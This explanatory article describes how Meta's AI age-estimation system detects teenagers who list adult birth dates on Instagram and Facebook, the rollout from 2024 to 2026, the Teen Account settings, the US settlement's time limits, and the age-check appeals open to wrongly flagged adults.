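# Meta's AI age detection and the move of teenagers into Teen Accounts worldwide

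## What did Meta announce in November 2026, and what was already in place?

On 9 November 2026 Meta, the US company that owns Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and Threads, announced that it was extending its AI age-estimation system to Instagram users worldwide. The system looks for accounts that list an adult birth date but probably belong to people aged 13 to 17. Meta switches these accounts to Teen Accounts, which have protective settings on by default, such as limits on who can message the user. Before this extension, teenagers in most countries could avoid Teen Accounts by giving a false birth date at sign-up.

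Meta also said it was still introducing the system on Facebook and planned to bring similar technology to Threads, its text-based social network, before the end of the year, according to Daily Pioneer's *Meta expands AI age checks on Instagram to identify teenagers worldwide* (2026). In November, parents in the United States would start receiving Instagram notifications explaining how Meta places teenagers in age-appropriate settings. A video in parents' feeds would link to an article by Larry Magid, an internet safety advocate.

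Meta expects the expansion to put "millions more" teenagers into Teen Accounts. Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026), a company post of 5 May, reports that hundreds of millions of teenagers had been enrolled in Teen Accounts across Instagram, Facebook and Messenger since 2024, and that the AI system had moved "millions of accounts" in the first four countries where it ran. Both figures are imprecise, but they suggest that most teenagers in Teen Accounts are there because they gave a teenage birth date, and that the AI system adds a smaller group who did not.

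The second figure counts every account that Meta moved, including those of adults whom the system mistook for teenagers. Husain reported in *Instagram to use AI to detect teens hiding their age* that Meta cited the teenagers it had already placed in Teen Accounts as its reason for going worldwide. However, a large number of moved accounts is not evidence that the system identified teenagers correctly.

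### Why a typed birth date is a weak check

Instagram asks new users for a date of birth. The resulting "stated age" depends entirely on what the user enters. A 14-year-old who wants an adult account can enter an earlier year, and the new account has no posts or activity yet to check the answer against.

When a user tries to change the birthday on an existing account from under 18 to over 18, Meta asks for an identity document or a face check by Yoti, a British company whose software estimates age from a person's face. Qureshi (2026), in *Instagram Expands AI Age Estimation to Teen Accounts Worldwide*, wrote that young users get around the restrictions "simply by changing their birth year", but Meta already had a check on that change. The gap is at sign-up, where a teenager who enters a false adult birth date avoids the check.

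Some teenagers may also have adult birth dates on their accounts because they lied when they were younger to get past the minimum age, rather than to avoid Teen Accounts. For example, a 10-year-old who claims to be 13 to open an account will be listed as 18 in Meta's records when they are really 15.

How many teenagers lie about their age depends partly on what they lose by telling the truth. *Age Assurance Online* (2026), a briefing from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes between using age checks to give young users safer default settings, such as no notifications at night, and using them to block minors altogether. It suggests that users may have less incentive to evade safer defaults than a ban, provided the defaults do not make the service worse for them. Teen Accounts use safer defaults, but they also limit messages and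 content, and a 16-year-old may well think that makes Instagram worse.

### Age assurance, age estimation and age verification

Writers on the subject use three similar terms, which press coverage often confuses. The broadest, age assurance, means any method of establishing a user's age or age range. It includes asking for a birth date, though that is a weak method.

Age estimation means inferring a likely age or age range from evidence, without proof. For example, software might read the birthday messages on an account and calculate that its owner is probably 15. Age verification means confirming an age from a reliable record, as when a user uploads a passport and the service checks the date of birth.

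The system that Meta expanded in November does account-based age estimation, which means it estimates a user's age from the account's content and activity. Meta doesn't have to ask the user for anything first, so it can run the system on accounts in bulk, including those of people who would never volunteer a document. However, the result is only a probability, whereas a passport would give Meta a date of birth.

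Meta's wording in its May post blurs this distinction. The company wrote that users who try to change their birthday to an adult one must "verify their age" with either an identity document or Yoti's face check. The face check produces another estimate, so only the document is verification in the strict sense.

None of the three terms means that a system works well, so a company can truthfully say it has age assurance in place while many of its young users pass as adults. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, warns in its *Report on the use of age assurance* that the systems on some services may have failed to identify large numbers of children.

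### Why the lines fall at 13 and 18

Meta requires everyone on Instagram and Facebook to be at least 13. This age limit comes from a US law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which has been in force since 2000. COPPA requires online services that are aimed at children, or that know a particular user is under 13, to obtain a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. Excluding these children is simpler for a general service such as Instagram than collecting their parents' consent, and 13 became the usual minimum age across social media, well beyond the United States.

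Meta treats everyone under 18, the age of legal adulthood in most countries, as a teenager and applies its default protections to them.

Meta treats suspected under-13s differently from teenagers who claim to be adults. If it decides that an account may belong to a child under 13, it deactivates the account, and the holder must prove their age to stop Meta from deleting it. A 15-year-old with an adult birth date keeps the account but gets new settings. PPC Land's *Meta’s AI can now spot underage users by their bone structure* describes two separate technologies, one for enforcing the minimum age and one for finding 13- to 17-year-olds who list an adult birthday. Meta announced changes to both on the same day in May 2026, and much of the coverage then was about the younger group. DW's *How Meta wants to profile 13-year-olds on Insta, Facebook* (2026), for example, is mainly about Meta's effort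 to remove under-13s, despite its title. The November announcement was about 13- to 17-year-olds.

Teen Account users younger than 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Expands Instagram AI Age Estimation to Teens Worldwide* (2026), while 16- and 17-year-olds do not. Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required large platforms to take reasonable steps to keep anyone under 16 from holding an account, so Teen Accounts there are only for 16- and 17-year-olds.

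### The rollout from 2024 to 2026

Meta rolled out Teen Accounts around the world on one schedule and the AI system that places people in them, despite their stated age, on another. Headlines described both rollouts as "worldwide."

Meta says it introduced Teen Accounts on Instagram in September 2024. In April 2025 it began bringing them to Facebook and Messenger, starting with the United States, Canada, the UK and Australia, and on 25 September 2025 it extended them to teenagers on both apps worldwide, according to CP24's *Meta activates Facebook ‘teen accounts’ worldwide* (2025). Engadget's *Meta rolls out teen accounts for Facebook and Messenger across the world* adds that Meta had made the accounts mandatory for all teenagers. In practice, this applied only to users Meta knew were teenagers, so a 15-year-old in Mexico whose account listed an adult birth date kept an adult account after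 September 2025.

The AI system, which was meant to reach that 15-year-old, spread more slowly. Meta announced it for the United States in April 2025 in *Working With Parents and New Technology to Enroll More Teens*. It later updated the post to extend "testing" to the UK, Canada and Australia, citing success in the US. According to Biometric Update's *Instagram’s AI age inference system goes live in Canada, UK, Australia*, this happened in September 2025, the same month Teen Accounts went worldwide on Facebook, so the two events are easy to confuse. From the start, Meta allowed for mistakes and gave people it moved into Teen Accounts an option to change their settings.

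By May 2026 Meta had stopped describing the system in those four countries as a test and called the launch successful. It expanded the system to the European Union and Brazil on Instagram, and brought it to Facebook for the first time.

| Date | App | Where Meta introduced the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Instagram | United States |
| September 2025 | Instagram | Canada, UK, Australia |
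| May 2026 | Instagram | 27 EU countries, Brazil |
| May 2026 | Facebook | United States |
| June 2026 (date given in May) | Facebook | UK, EU |
| November 2026 | Instagram | Rest of the world |
| Late 2026 (planned) | Threads | Worldwide |

On Instagram, the system covered 32 countries before November: the first four, the 27 EU members, and Brazil. These include many of Meta's richest markets and several of the countries whose governments have pressed it hardest over children's safety. The system did not cover India, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico or Nigeria.

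It is unclear whether Meta's AI detection of teenagers had reached India before the worldwide expansion in November. In June 2026, the company's Indian policy director listed "AI-powered age detection" among new protections for teenagers in Meta's *Strengthening Teen Accounts With New Safety Updates on Instagram and Facebook* (2026), but India was not on the list of countries Meta had given in May. The phrase may refer to the detection of under-13s, since Meta had said in May that many of its improvements to that work were already available worldwide. The announcement may also have been a global press release to which Meta added the Indian director's name.

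### What was new in November

The main change in November was that Meta began extending the system to Instagram users worldwide, which it had said in May it aimed to do during the year. The announcement changed little on Instagram for a teenager in Chicago or Manchester whose account gave an adult birth date, because Meta had been looking for such accounts there since 2025. But Meta could now override the stated age of the 15-year-old in Mexico.

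Press accounts of the announcement give little sign of a new technique. They describe software that looks for clues such as mentions of school grades and birthday celebrations in posts, comments, bios and captions. Meta had listed the same clues in May, when it explained how it finds children under 13. Daily Pioneer also mentions software that examines photos and videos for general clues such as height and bone structure. Meta had presented that in May too, as an aid to removing under-13s that was available only in some countries. Nothing in these accounts shows that Instagram began using it in November to tell 16-year-olds from 19-year-olds.

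Australia is a partial exception, because Meta has started to use a new source of evidence there. According to EconoTimes, a parent can choose to have Apple's app store confirm a teenager's age and assign an age range, which Apple then passes to an app's developer when the teenager downloads the app. This app-store age signal does not depend on what the user has posted, so it can help with new or nearly empty accounts, where account-based estimation has the least data. It helps only if a parent has set it up. Meta takes part voluntarily, and argues that protection will stay uneven until the law requires app stores to verify ages and obtain parents' consent.

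The notices to parents were a smaller change. Meta had sent notifications to American parents before, and in those from May 2026 it advised them on how to check a teenager's stated age and talk about why it should be correct. In the November notices, Meta explains what it does itself to place teenagers in the right settings.

The expansion came three months after Meta's August 2026 settlement with US state attorneys general, in which the company promised better technology for finding teenagers who give adult birth dates. The settlement may have affected the timing or the effort Meta put in, but it cannot have been the origin of the plan. Meta had published its plan for a worldwide rollout in May, before the settlement, and had been using the system on American Instagram users for more than a year by then.

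## How does the system estimate age from an account?

Meta's trained model uses evidence from an account to estimate whether the holder is an adult or a teenager. If the estimate passes a cut-off that Meta has chosen, Meta moves the account into Teen Account settings.

Coverage of the November expansion, such as MobileSyrup's *Meta AI age detection feature is going global* (2026), focuses on the outcome. Meta (2022) gives the fullest description of the earlier steps in a technical post on how its "adult classifier" distinguishes people aged 18 and over from those aged 13 to 17. The system Meta took worldwide is probably a version of this classifier, though Meta has not confirmed it. The two do the same job, and when Meta began moving accounts in April 2025, it wrote that it had used AI to determine age ranges "for some time" and that the big change was using it to move accounts.

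### Classifiers, labels and thresholds

A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories, as a spam filter sorts email. Programmers train an age classifier on examples because writing its rules by hand would take thousands of rules, many of which would conflict. Each example is an account labeled "adult" or "teen". The program calculates an answer, compares it with the label, and adjusts the weight it gives to each clue so that its next answer comes closer. After many examples, it can score accounts that have no label.

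The score is usually a number between 0 and 1, which engineers can treat as a probability if they have checked it against real cases. The threshold is the score at which Meta acts. With a threshold of 0.9 for "probably a teenager", Meta would move an account that scored 0.93 and leave one that scored 0.85. If Meta lowered the threshold to 0.8, it would catch more teenagers but also flag more adults, using the same model.

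Setting the threshold therefore means deciding which mistakes matter more. In 2022, Meta described risks from both kinds. A teenager classified as an adult could get into features such as Facebook Dating. If the model classifies an adult as a teenager, that person loses access to adult features and might also escape the rule that stops adults from messaging teenagers who don't follow them.

### Where the labels came from

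The birth date a user typed in is the easiest label to obtain, but it is least reliable for users who claim to be adults. Few adults have a reason to claim to be 14, so accounts with a stated teenage age are fairly reliable examples of accounts that don't belong to adults. Accounts with a stated adult age, however, include the teenagers Meta is looking for. A model trained only on these dates would learn to treat some 15-year-olds as adults.

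Diwanji (2021), in *How Do We Know Someone Is Old Enough to Use Our Apps?*, wrote that Meta trained its age-detection technology on several signals, including birthday messages that contain an age. A year later Meta described how it tested the model. Staff picked out posts that seemed to be strong evidence of age, such as birthday posts, and removed identifying details. Reviewers then judged whether an adult or a teenager had written each one. Meta used their judgements as the labels in an "evaluation dataset" and checked the model against it each time it retrained the model.

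Labeling ages from public birthday posts is better than trusting the sign-up form, but people with such posts tend to have active accounts and friends who write to them. Someone who only watches videos leaves reviewers nothing to label, so good results on the evaluation dataset are weak evidence that the system works on quiet accounts. Meta wrote that it had a "sophisticated framework" for making the dataset representative but did not describe it.

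Meta has not given a comparable description of its labels since. In May 2026 a spokesperson told DW that the company does not currently train its AI on data from children under 13. Nina Kolleck, an education researcher at Potsdam University, pointed out in the same article that such systems have to learn from data that support conclusions about age. It is therefore unclear how Meta's software learns to recognise a ten-year-old. For 13- to 17-year-olds, existing Teen Accounts could supply examples.

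### Bios, captions and comments

Meta cites the same text clues, school grades and birthday celebrations, whatever age group it is looking for. In August, for example, Meta (2026) listed them for finding under-16s in Australia. A school year can help with all these searches because it narrows a pupil's age to a year or two. An English pupil who writes "Year 10" in a bio is 14 or 15. The clue is less useful near 18, since the last year of school usually includes both 17- and 18-year-olds.

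The software also has to determine whose school year a post refers to. A mother may write that her daughter is starting ninth grade, a teacher may mention ninth grade every week, and a 30-year-old may post an old class photo. A simple keyword search would flag all of them. A model that processes the whole sentence and the rest of the profile can make fewer of these mistakes, which is presumably why Meta calls these "contextual clues".

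The way people write gives some indication of their age, even when they don't mention school. In 2022 Meta was testing models that looked for writing styles common among adults or teenagers. Schler, Koppel, Argamon and colleagues had already trained a classifier on the vocabulary and style of thousands of blogs in *Effects of Age and Gender on Blogging* (2006). It separated bloggers aged 13 to 17 from those aged 23 to 27 with about 87% accuracy, and from those in their mid-thirties and forties with more than 96%.

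However, the researchers had left out bloggers aged 18 to 22 to make the groups distinct. Meta can't leave out this group, which includes the adults who write most like 17-year-olds. *How Old Do You Think I Am?* (Nguyen, Gravel, Trieschnigg and colleagues, 2013), a study of Dutch Twitter users, is somewhat encouraging. It found that people's language changes most when they are young, and that its software judged age better than human readers did. But slang dates quickly, so a model trained on one year's teenagers will slowly become less accurate, which is one reason for Meta to keep retraining.

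### Birthday messages and linked accounts

A birthday message that indicates the user's age is probably the best clue in an account's text. Diwanji gave the examples "Happy 21st Bday!" and "Happy Quinceañera", which refers to the Latin American celebration of a girl's fifteenth birthday. The software can add the years since the message was posted, so a message from 2024 still indicates the user's age in 2026.

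Most birthday messages don't mention an age, though, and some that do are jokes, such as wishing a 40-year-old a happy 21st. The date of the message doesn't help much either, because a teenager who entered the right day and month but the wrong year will still get birthday messages on the date listed on the account.

If a user has linked Facebook and Instagram accounts, Meta also applies the age given on one to the other, according to Diwanji. This catches teenagers who gave their real age on only one account, but not those who gave the same false birth date on both.

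### Friends, likes and viewing habits

Some evidence doesn't depend on the user posting anything. Meta's 2022 description includes the account's creation date and how the person interacts with other profiles and content, because people of the same age tend to respond similarly to some kinds of content. The Associated Press report *Meta’s $18 billion settlement bets on AI* (Ortutay, 2026) lists the posts people like, comment on or linger over, who their friends are, and when they log in. Someone who is offline during school hours may be a student, but could also be a teacher or another adult whose job keeps them off their phone.

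Likes carry information about age. In *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used the Facebook Likes of about 58,000 American volunteers to predict their personal characteristics. Predicted and actual age had a correlation of 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. That is strong for such trivial data, but a correlation across the whole adult age range mostly reflects the difference between people in their twenties and those in their fifties. It is poor evidence that Likes can distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

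Friends' ages may be a more useful clue for teenagers, who spend their days in classes with people born within a year of them. In *The Anatomy of the Facebook Social Graph*, Ugander and colleagues (2011) examined the friendships of 721 million users and found that people strongly favour friends of about their own age. An account with a stated age of 22 and a hundred 15-year-old friends is therefore unusual.

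Meta knows the ages of many of a user's friends only from what those friends typed. If a whole class added three years to their ages to join Instagram early, each of them would appear at 15 to be an ordinary 18-year-old with 18-year-old friends. The software can detect this only if it has better evidence of some of their ages, such as a birthday message or an identity document, and can use that evidence to estimate the ages of the others.

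Other clues indicate that a user is an adult. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, speculated that Meta might count users as adults if their Facebook accounts are more than 18 years old or if they are married to someone whose age Meta has established (EFF, 2026). Instagram opened in 2010, so none of its accounts is that old yet. Still, a person who joined in 2015 at age ten would be about 21 now, so a long history is decent evidence of adulthood unless the account has a new owner.

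It is unclear how much weight Meta now gives to behaviour. Its May 2026 post originally said that "text and interactions" helped it find under-13s, according to the wording Ortutay quoted. The corrected wording mentions only text, but the post still lists estimating age from "someone's activity" among Meta's existing measures, so the company has evidently not stopped using this kind of evidence.

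### Photos and videos

Meta introduced visual analysis in May 2026 to help find children under 13. It is meant especially for accounts with little text. Biometric Update's *Meta uses AI profiling to infer user age, enforce teen restrictions* preserves the original announcement, which said the software looked at "general themes and visual cues, for example height or bone structure". That phrase produced most of the headlines, and Meta removed it in a correction on 31 July. The company now says its AI uses no biometric data to identify whether a person is underage, creates no "facial fingerprints", and has learned to recognise general visual patterns that suggest someone underage is in the picture.

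Meta called this a clarification and did not say it had changed the software. Both descriptions could be true of the same system. An image classifier normally learns from labelled pictures without being told to measure a jaw or a leg. It may respond to toys, school uniforms or the number of candles on a cake, and also to body proportions, even if nobody chose them. "Bone structure" may have been an attempt to describe this in ordinary words. Photographs don't show bones, and height is hard to judge from one unless something of known size is nearby.

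A person's body is a better guide to whether they are a child than to whether they have turned 18. Girls usually reach nearly their adult height by about 15 and boys a couple of years later, so height does little to distinguish a 17-year-old from a 20-year-old. Faces give more information. Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool (2018), in *Deep Expectation of Real and Apparent Age from a Single Image Without Facial Landmarks*, trained a model on half a million pictures of celebrities and tested it on a standard collection of police photographs. Its estimates were wrong by about 2.7 years on average. An error of that size is enough to put many people close to 18 in the wrong age group, and age is harder to estimate from holiday snapshots than from police photographs.

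### Is visual analysis facial recognition?

Facial recognition identifies a person. The software converts a face into a template, a string of numbers that stays roughly the same across pictures of that person, and compares it with stored templates to find a match. Age estimation takes in a picture and gives out an age or a category without comparing the face with stored ones, so it can be used on a stranger. Meta is therefore right to distinguish the two, and software of the kind it describes could not by itself name anyone.

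Biometric Update objects that Meta does collect biometric data, since it analyses people's bodies and faces. Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of "biometric". The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, limits the term to data from technical processing that allows or confirms the unique identification of a person. In ordinary speech it covers any measurement of the body, so an age estimator could be biometric in the everyday sense without meeting the legal definition. Meta's critics can't check from outside whether the software discards its numerical description of a face once it has produced an age.

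Avoiding facial recognition also makes it harder to estimate the account holder's age, because a photo may show somebody else. A father's account can contain hundreds of photos of an eight-year-old and none of the father. The software could compare faces across the account to work out who appears in the selfies, but matching faces is the central operation of facial recognition. Without it, the software has to rely on captions, the profile picture, or the way selfies look. Meta's corrected wording refers to someone underage being "in the photo", which is a much weaker finding than an underage person owning the account. Meta would therefore need to combine visual clues with text, as it says it does.

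### One invented account, step by step

Sofía is 15 and lives in Guadalajara, Mexico. Her stated age on Instagram is 20. Her bio gives her year at secondary school, her aunt congratulated her on her *quinceañera* in a comment, and most of the people she exchanges messages and likes with are between 14 and 16.

Suppose that one in 20 Mexican accounts with a stated age of 20 belongs to a teenager. With no other information, the odds that Sofía is a teenager are 1 to 19. Each clue then multiplies the odds by how much more common it is on teenagers' accounts than on adults'. The figures here are made up, and Meta's model is certainly more complicated.

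| Evidence | Multiply odds by | Odds, teenager to adult | Probability of a teenager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated age of 20 | – | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| *Quinceañera* comment | 10 | 10 to 19 | 34% |
| Friends mostly 14 to 16 | 12 | 120 to 19 | 86% |
| School year in bio | 3 | 360 to 19 | 95% |

Meta moves Sofía into a Teen Account if the threshold is 90% but not if it is 97%, even though the evidence would convince most people who looked at her profile that she is a teenager.

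Her volleyball coach is 20, but follows the whole team and names their school year in the bio, though there is no *quinceañera* comment. The odds that the coach is a teenager come to 36 to 19, or a probability of about 65%. The system would wrongly move the coach into a Teen Account at a threshold of 60%, but not at 90%.

The calculation also overstates how likely the coach is to be a teenager. Having young friends and mentioning a school year are both signs of spending time at a school, so multiplying them partly counts the same fact twice. A classifier can learn to discount such overlaps if its training examples include enough coaches.

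The software would have little besides viewing habits to estimate age from if a user left their bio blank, kept their relatives off Instagram and followed only celebrities. Sofía, the 14-year-old daughter of a woman DW interviewed in Bremen, Germany, said Meta's search for under-13s might miss them because many users "keep everything very anonymous".

### What Meta has not published

Meta has described the kinds of evidence it uses, but outsiders would need much more to judge the system:

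- Meta has not said whether it uses one model or several, or whether the 2022 classifier is still part of the system.
- It has not separated the clues it uses to find 13- to 17-year-olds from those it uses to find younger children, or given the weight of any clue.
- The threshold is secret. Meta may use different thresholds in different countries, or for users it thinks are 13 and 17.
- It has not said how much evidence an account must contain before the model gives a score, or how often it scores the same account again.
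- It gave no accuracy figures with the May announcement, as eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* (2026) pointed out.

Meta has a fair reason to keep some details of the system private, because teenagers could use a list of the clues and their weights to avoid detection. That reason hardly applies to its results by country and language, which wouldn't help a teenager pass as an adult.

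Those results matter more now that the system is worldwide. In 2022 Meta wrote that before using the classifier in a new country, it evaluated it there and compared its accuracy for different groups, including people who had joined the service recently. Each language required fluent reviewers, and collecting enough labels could take "years". In November 2026 Meta expanded from 32 countries to the rest of the world in a single announcement. It may have spent the four years since 2022 building datasets in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Hausa. It may also have come to rely on newer language models that can read many languages without separate training for each, though it would still need labelled examples to measure their accuracy. Meta has not said which languages it has tested.

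## What happens to an account judged to belong to a teenager?

When the system classifies an account as probably belonging to a teenager, Meta switches it to Teen Account settings. The user keeps the account and everything in it. An adult misclassified as a teenager can ask Meta to undo the change, but has Teen Account settings in the meantime. Meta is harsher with users it suspects of being under 13.

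This section uses three invented users as examples. Sofía is the 15-year-old in Guadalajara whose Instagram account lists her as 20. Owen is 22, lives in Columbus, Ohio, and sells his photographs through a public Instagram account. Carla is 11, lives in Tucson, Arizona, and already has a Teen Account because she told Instagram she was 13.

### The move into a Teen Account

Meta can switch Sofía's account to Teen Account settings without her consent. Meta says people it moves by mistake have an "option to change their settings".

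That wording could mean that users can simply switch the settings back, or that they must first prove they are adults. They probably need proof, because Meta asks for a document or a Yoti face check when it suspects someone of misrepresenting their age to avoid its protections.

Meta's announcements don't show the notice a user receives or specify whether it includes the evidence behind the decision. If it did, Owen could point out that the school year in his bio refers to a team he photographs. But Sofía would also learn which line of her bio to delete before opening another account.

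Sofía can accept the new settings, ask a parent to loosen them, or try to pass the age check. In Australia she would be too young to have an account.

### Default settings on Instagram, Facebook and Messenger

Sofía's account becomes private, so strangers can no longer see her posts and she has to approve new followers. Her existing followers stay unless she removes them. Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts* groups the other restrictions into limits on who can contact teenagers, what they see and how long they spend on the app. Facebook and Messenger have similar defaults, adapted to how people use each app.

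| Setting | Instagram | Facebook | Messenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees posts | Approved followers | Friends | – |
| Who can send messages | People the teenager follows or is already connected to | Messenger's rules apply | Facebook friends and other connections, such as people they have messaged before |
| Content | 13+ setting | 13+ setting, including limits on pages, groups and events | Limits on links to unsuitable Facebook content |
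| Tags | Only from people the teenager follows | Teenager reviews tagged posts before they appear on the profile | – |
| Live video | Under-16s need a parent's approval | Off for all; under-16s need a parent to turn it on | – |
| Time | Reminder after 60 minutes a day | Reminder after 60 minutes a day | – |
| Night | Notifications muted from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | Notifications muted from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | – |

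As an exception to Messenger's contact rule, people who know the teenager's phone number can send a message request, though they can't start a chat directly, according to Meta's *Facebook and Messenger Teen Accounts* (2025).

On Facebook, the audience setting covers the teenager's future posts, stories and reels. Meta does not list old posts among its changes, so a teenager who posted publicly under an adult birth date may need to restrict those posts by hand. On Instagram, making an account private also hides old posts.

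The "13+" content setting is named after film ratings. By default, teenagers typically see posts similar to what might appear in a film rated for ages 13 and over. Meta limits their ability to follow or interact with accounts that mainly share unsuitable material, and blocks search results for words such as "alcohol" and "gore". It already blocked some searches about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Meta is still working on catching misspelled versions of the newly blocked words, so some misspelled searches may get through.

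The setting has less to filter on Messenger, where teenagers mostly see content from people they know. There, it limits their ability to open links to unsuitable Facebook content or chat with accounts that mainly share it, according to Digital Watch's *Meta expands Teen Account protections across its platforms*. Instagram also has a stricter option called Limited Content, which Meta planned to bring to Facebook and Messenger later in 2026.

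The 60-minute reminder and the night setting don't lock teenagers out. They can dismiss the reminder and keep scrolling, or open Instagram at 2 a.m. with notifications muted. Outside researchers have tested whether these settings change what teenagers experience.

### Which settings a parent controls

Only under-16s need a parent's permission to loosen the other settings, but no teenager can leave the 13+ content setting without a parent's approval, according to Meta's guidance for parents on Facebook and Messenger. A 17-year-old can therefore make new posts public again, but can't choose to see adult content.

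The rule for under-16s also covers two settings that Meta tightened in April 2025. PPC Land's *Meta's 13+ content shield goes global* reports that under-16s need approval to broadcast live or to turn off certain protections in direct messages, including one that hides unwanted images.

Parents get more control if they use supervision, a set of tools that links their account to the teenager's. A parent sends an invitation, and if a 16- or 17-year-old opts in, the stricter permission rule applies to all their settings. Supervision is available for ages 13 to 17, or 14 to 17 in some regions.

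A supervising parent can set a daily limit that closes the app and schedule breaks when the teenager can't open it. On Facebook and Messenger, parents can also see who the teenager is friends with, has blocked, and has chatted with in the past seven days. They can see the topics the teenager has asked Meta's AI assistant about over the same period. None of the tools Meta lists shows parents the text of private messages.

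In June 2026 Meta extended another Instagram feature to the EU, Brazil and India. It alerts supervising parents if their teenager repeatedly searches for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short period. Moving Sofía's account would not by itself give her parents any of these alerts or controls. They would have to set up supervision, which they can't do if they don't know the account exists.

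Meta's announcements don't make clear which permission rule applies to Sofía. The system has decided that she is probably under 18, but the rule depends on whether she is under 16. The classifier Meta described in 2022 sorted people only into adults and teenagers, so its result can't determine which rule to use. If Meta treated every flagged user as 15, an adult like Owen would need a parent's permission to make his account public again, but if it treated them all as 17, Sofía could undo most of the changes in a few minutes.

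Meta reported in April 2025 that 97% of teenagers aged 13 to 15 had stayed in the default protections. The figure can't show how people like Sofía respond, because Meta had only begun testing the automatic moves that month. Teenagers who gave their real age were also probably more willing to accept the settings than those who had avoided them, and under-16s needed permission to leave.

### The two-hour limit and night block in the United States

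Teenagers in most of the United States will get stricter time limits under the August 2026 settlement. Meta (2026) lists 52 attorneys general who joined it, from 48 states (all but Florida and New Mexico), the District of Columbia and three territories. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* reports that the judgment took effect on 27 August and gave Meta six months to change its products. The new limits are therefore due by late February 2027.

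The main change is a daily limit of two hours across Instagram and Facebook combined. Opening a second account doesn't give the teenager more time if Meta detects that the same person is using both.

Teenagers, including 16- and 17-year-olds, need a parent's permission to turn the limit off. A 17-year-old in Ohio will therefore be able to change most privacy settings alone, but will need a parent's permission to spend more than two hours on the apps.

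Meta will also block teenagers from the apps between midnight and 6 a.m. by default. During those hours they can't post or look at their feed, stories or reels. Meta says that lifting the two-hour limit requires a parent's permission, but it doesn't say who can turn off the night block.

Direct messages are exempt from both restrictions so that teenagers can stay in touch with friends and family. A teenager who has used up the two hours can still message a group chat.

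Before reaching the limit, teenagers will see a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and further prompts when their daily total reaches 60 and 90 minutes. Meta will mute most notifications between 8 a.m. and 3 p.m., except for direct messages and alerts about safety or account security. It will also hide the number of likes on posts by default, and let teenagers turn off autoplay or choose a feed that its recommendation software hasn't personalised. Parents can make either choice for them.

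Meta has committed to the two-hour limit and the night block for five years. If TikTok and YouTube agree to the same terms, the commitment will last ten years, the time limit will drop to one hour per app, and the night block will expand to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

These rules make a mistake more harmful to American adults. If Meta wrongly flags Owen today, his account becomes private and new customers can't see his photographs. From February he could also lose access to his feed after two hours, until he proves that he is 22.

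### How a wrongly flagged adult proves their age

Owen can use an identity document or a face check. The face check is quicker for most people, and doesn't require a document. Instagram's help page, which carries a 2023 date, describes how it works:

1. Owen records a video selfie in the app. He needs good light and an uncovered face, and has to turn his head left, right, up and down. The movements presumably make it harder to pass off a photograph of someone older.
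2. Instagram sends an image from the video to Yoti, with no other information about him.
3. Yoti's software estimates his age from his facial features and sends the estimate to Instagram.
4. Instagram and Yoti delete the image.
5. Instagram notifies him of the result.

The last three steps can take up to 20 minutes, and Owen can keep using Instagram while he waits. According to the page, the face check is available only in some countries, though Meta may have extended it since. An adult in a country without it would need a document.

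Owen is 22, which is close enough to 18 that Yoti's software may wrongly place him under 18, as Meta's did, especially if he looks young for his age. A passport or driving licence would prove his age, if he has one and is willing to share it.

When Meta introduced the checks in the United States in 2022, users had a third option. They could ask three mutual followers aged at least 18 to confirm their age, according to Axios' *Instagram cracks down on young users who lie about their age* (2022). This would have helped an adult who looks young and has no identity document. Meta's May 2026 post doesn't mention this option.

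What happens to the material a user submits depends on its type. For the face check, Meta promised in *Introducing New Ways to Verify Age on Instagram* (2022) that both companies would delete the video after confirming the user's age, and that the information would not appear on the user's profile.

What happens to uploaded documents is less clear. Axios reported in 2022 that Instagram deleted uploaded IDs within 30 days. In Australia, users who have lost access by mistake because of the under-16 law can send a video selfie or a government ID through Yoti, which deletes the information after the check, according to *Information from age-restricted platforms*, a page from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. Neither source covers how long Meta now keeps documents sent from Ohio or Mexico.

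These promises cover the pictures and documents, but Meta presumably has to keep the result of the age check, or its system might flag Owen again the next time it scores his account.

### Limits on repeated attempts

The settlement limits how often a user in a participating state can try to pass an age check. It allows three attempts per method in 24 hours, four in a month and six in two years.

Without a limit on attempts, a teenager might eventually pass as an adult by chance. If a 17-year-old has a 10% chance of passing each time, and one result doesn't affect the next, the chance of passing at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. This is 27% after three attempts, 47% after six and 96% after thirty.

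Real attempts aren't independent, because the software will usually give similar estimates for the same face. Extra tries therefore help less than the calculation suggests. Still, a teenager can change the lighting, put on makeup or grow a moustache between attempts.

The same limits can keep an adult in a Teen Account. If Owen fails the face check three times one evening because his bedroom is dark, he has to wait until the next day to try again, and he then has one more face check that month. He would do better to use his driving licence.

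Owen might not want to give Meta either his face or his licence. Under the settlement, Meta must treat a user who declines a further check as a teenager. From February, a 22-year-old who refused would need a parent's permission to turn off the two-hour limit. The rule prevents teenagers from escaping the settings by ignoring the request, but it leaves adults to correct Meta's mistakes. EFF points out that the settlement lets wrongly flagged adults appeal but doesn't limit how many there can be.

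Sofía is in Mexico, where the settlement doesn't apply, so Meta can set its own limit on how many times she can try. If Yoti's check wrongly finds that she is an adult, Meta will have stronger evidence for that than the birth date she typed in, and the mistake could be harder to correct later.

### What happens to a suspected under-13

Carla has a Teen Account, but she is too young for any account under Meta's rules. Once Meta suspects this, it deactivates her account and will delete it unless she proves her age.

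Like Owen, she can prove her age with identification or a video submitted through an outside company, according to Straight Arrow News' *Meta announces new age-verification safeguards, but the kids aren’t having it*. She has to show that she is at least 13, not 18. Meta's May post gives no deadline for doing so.

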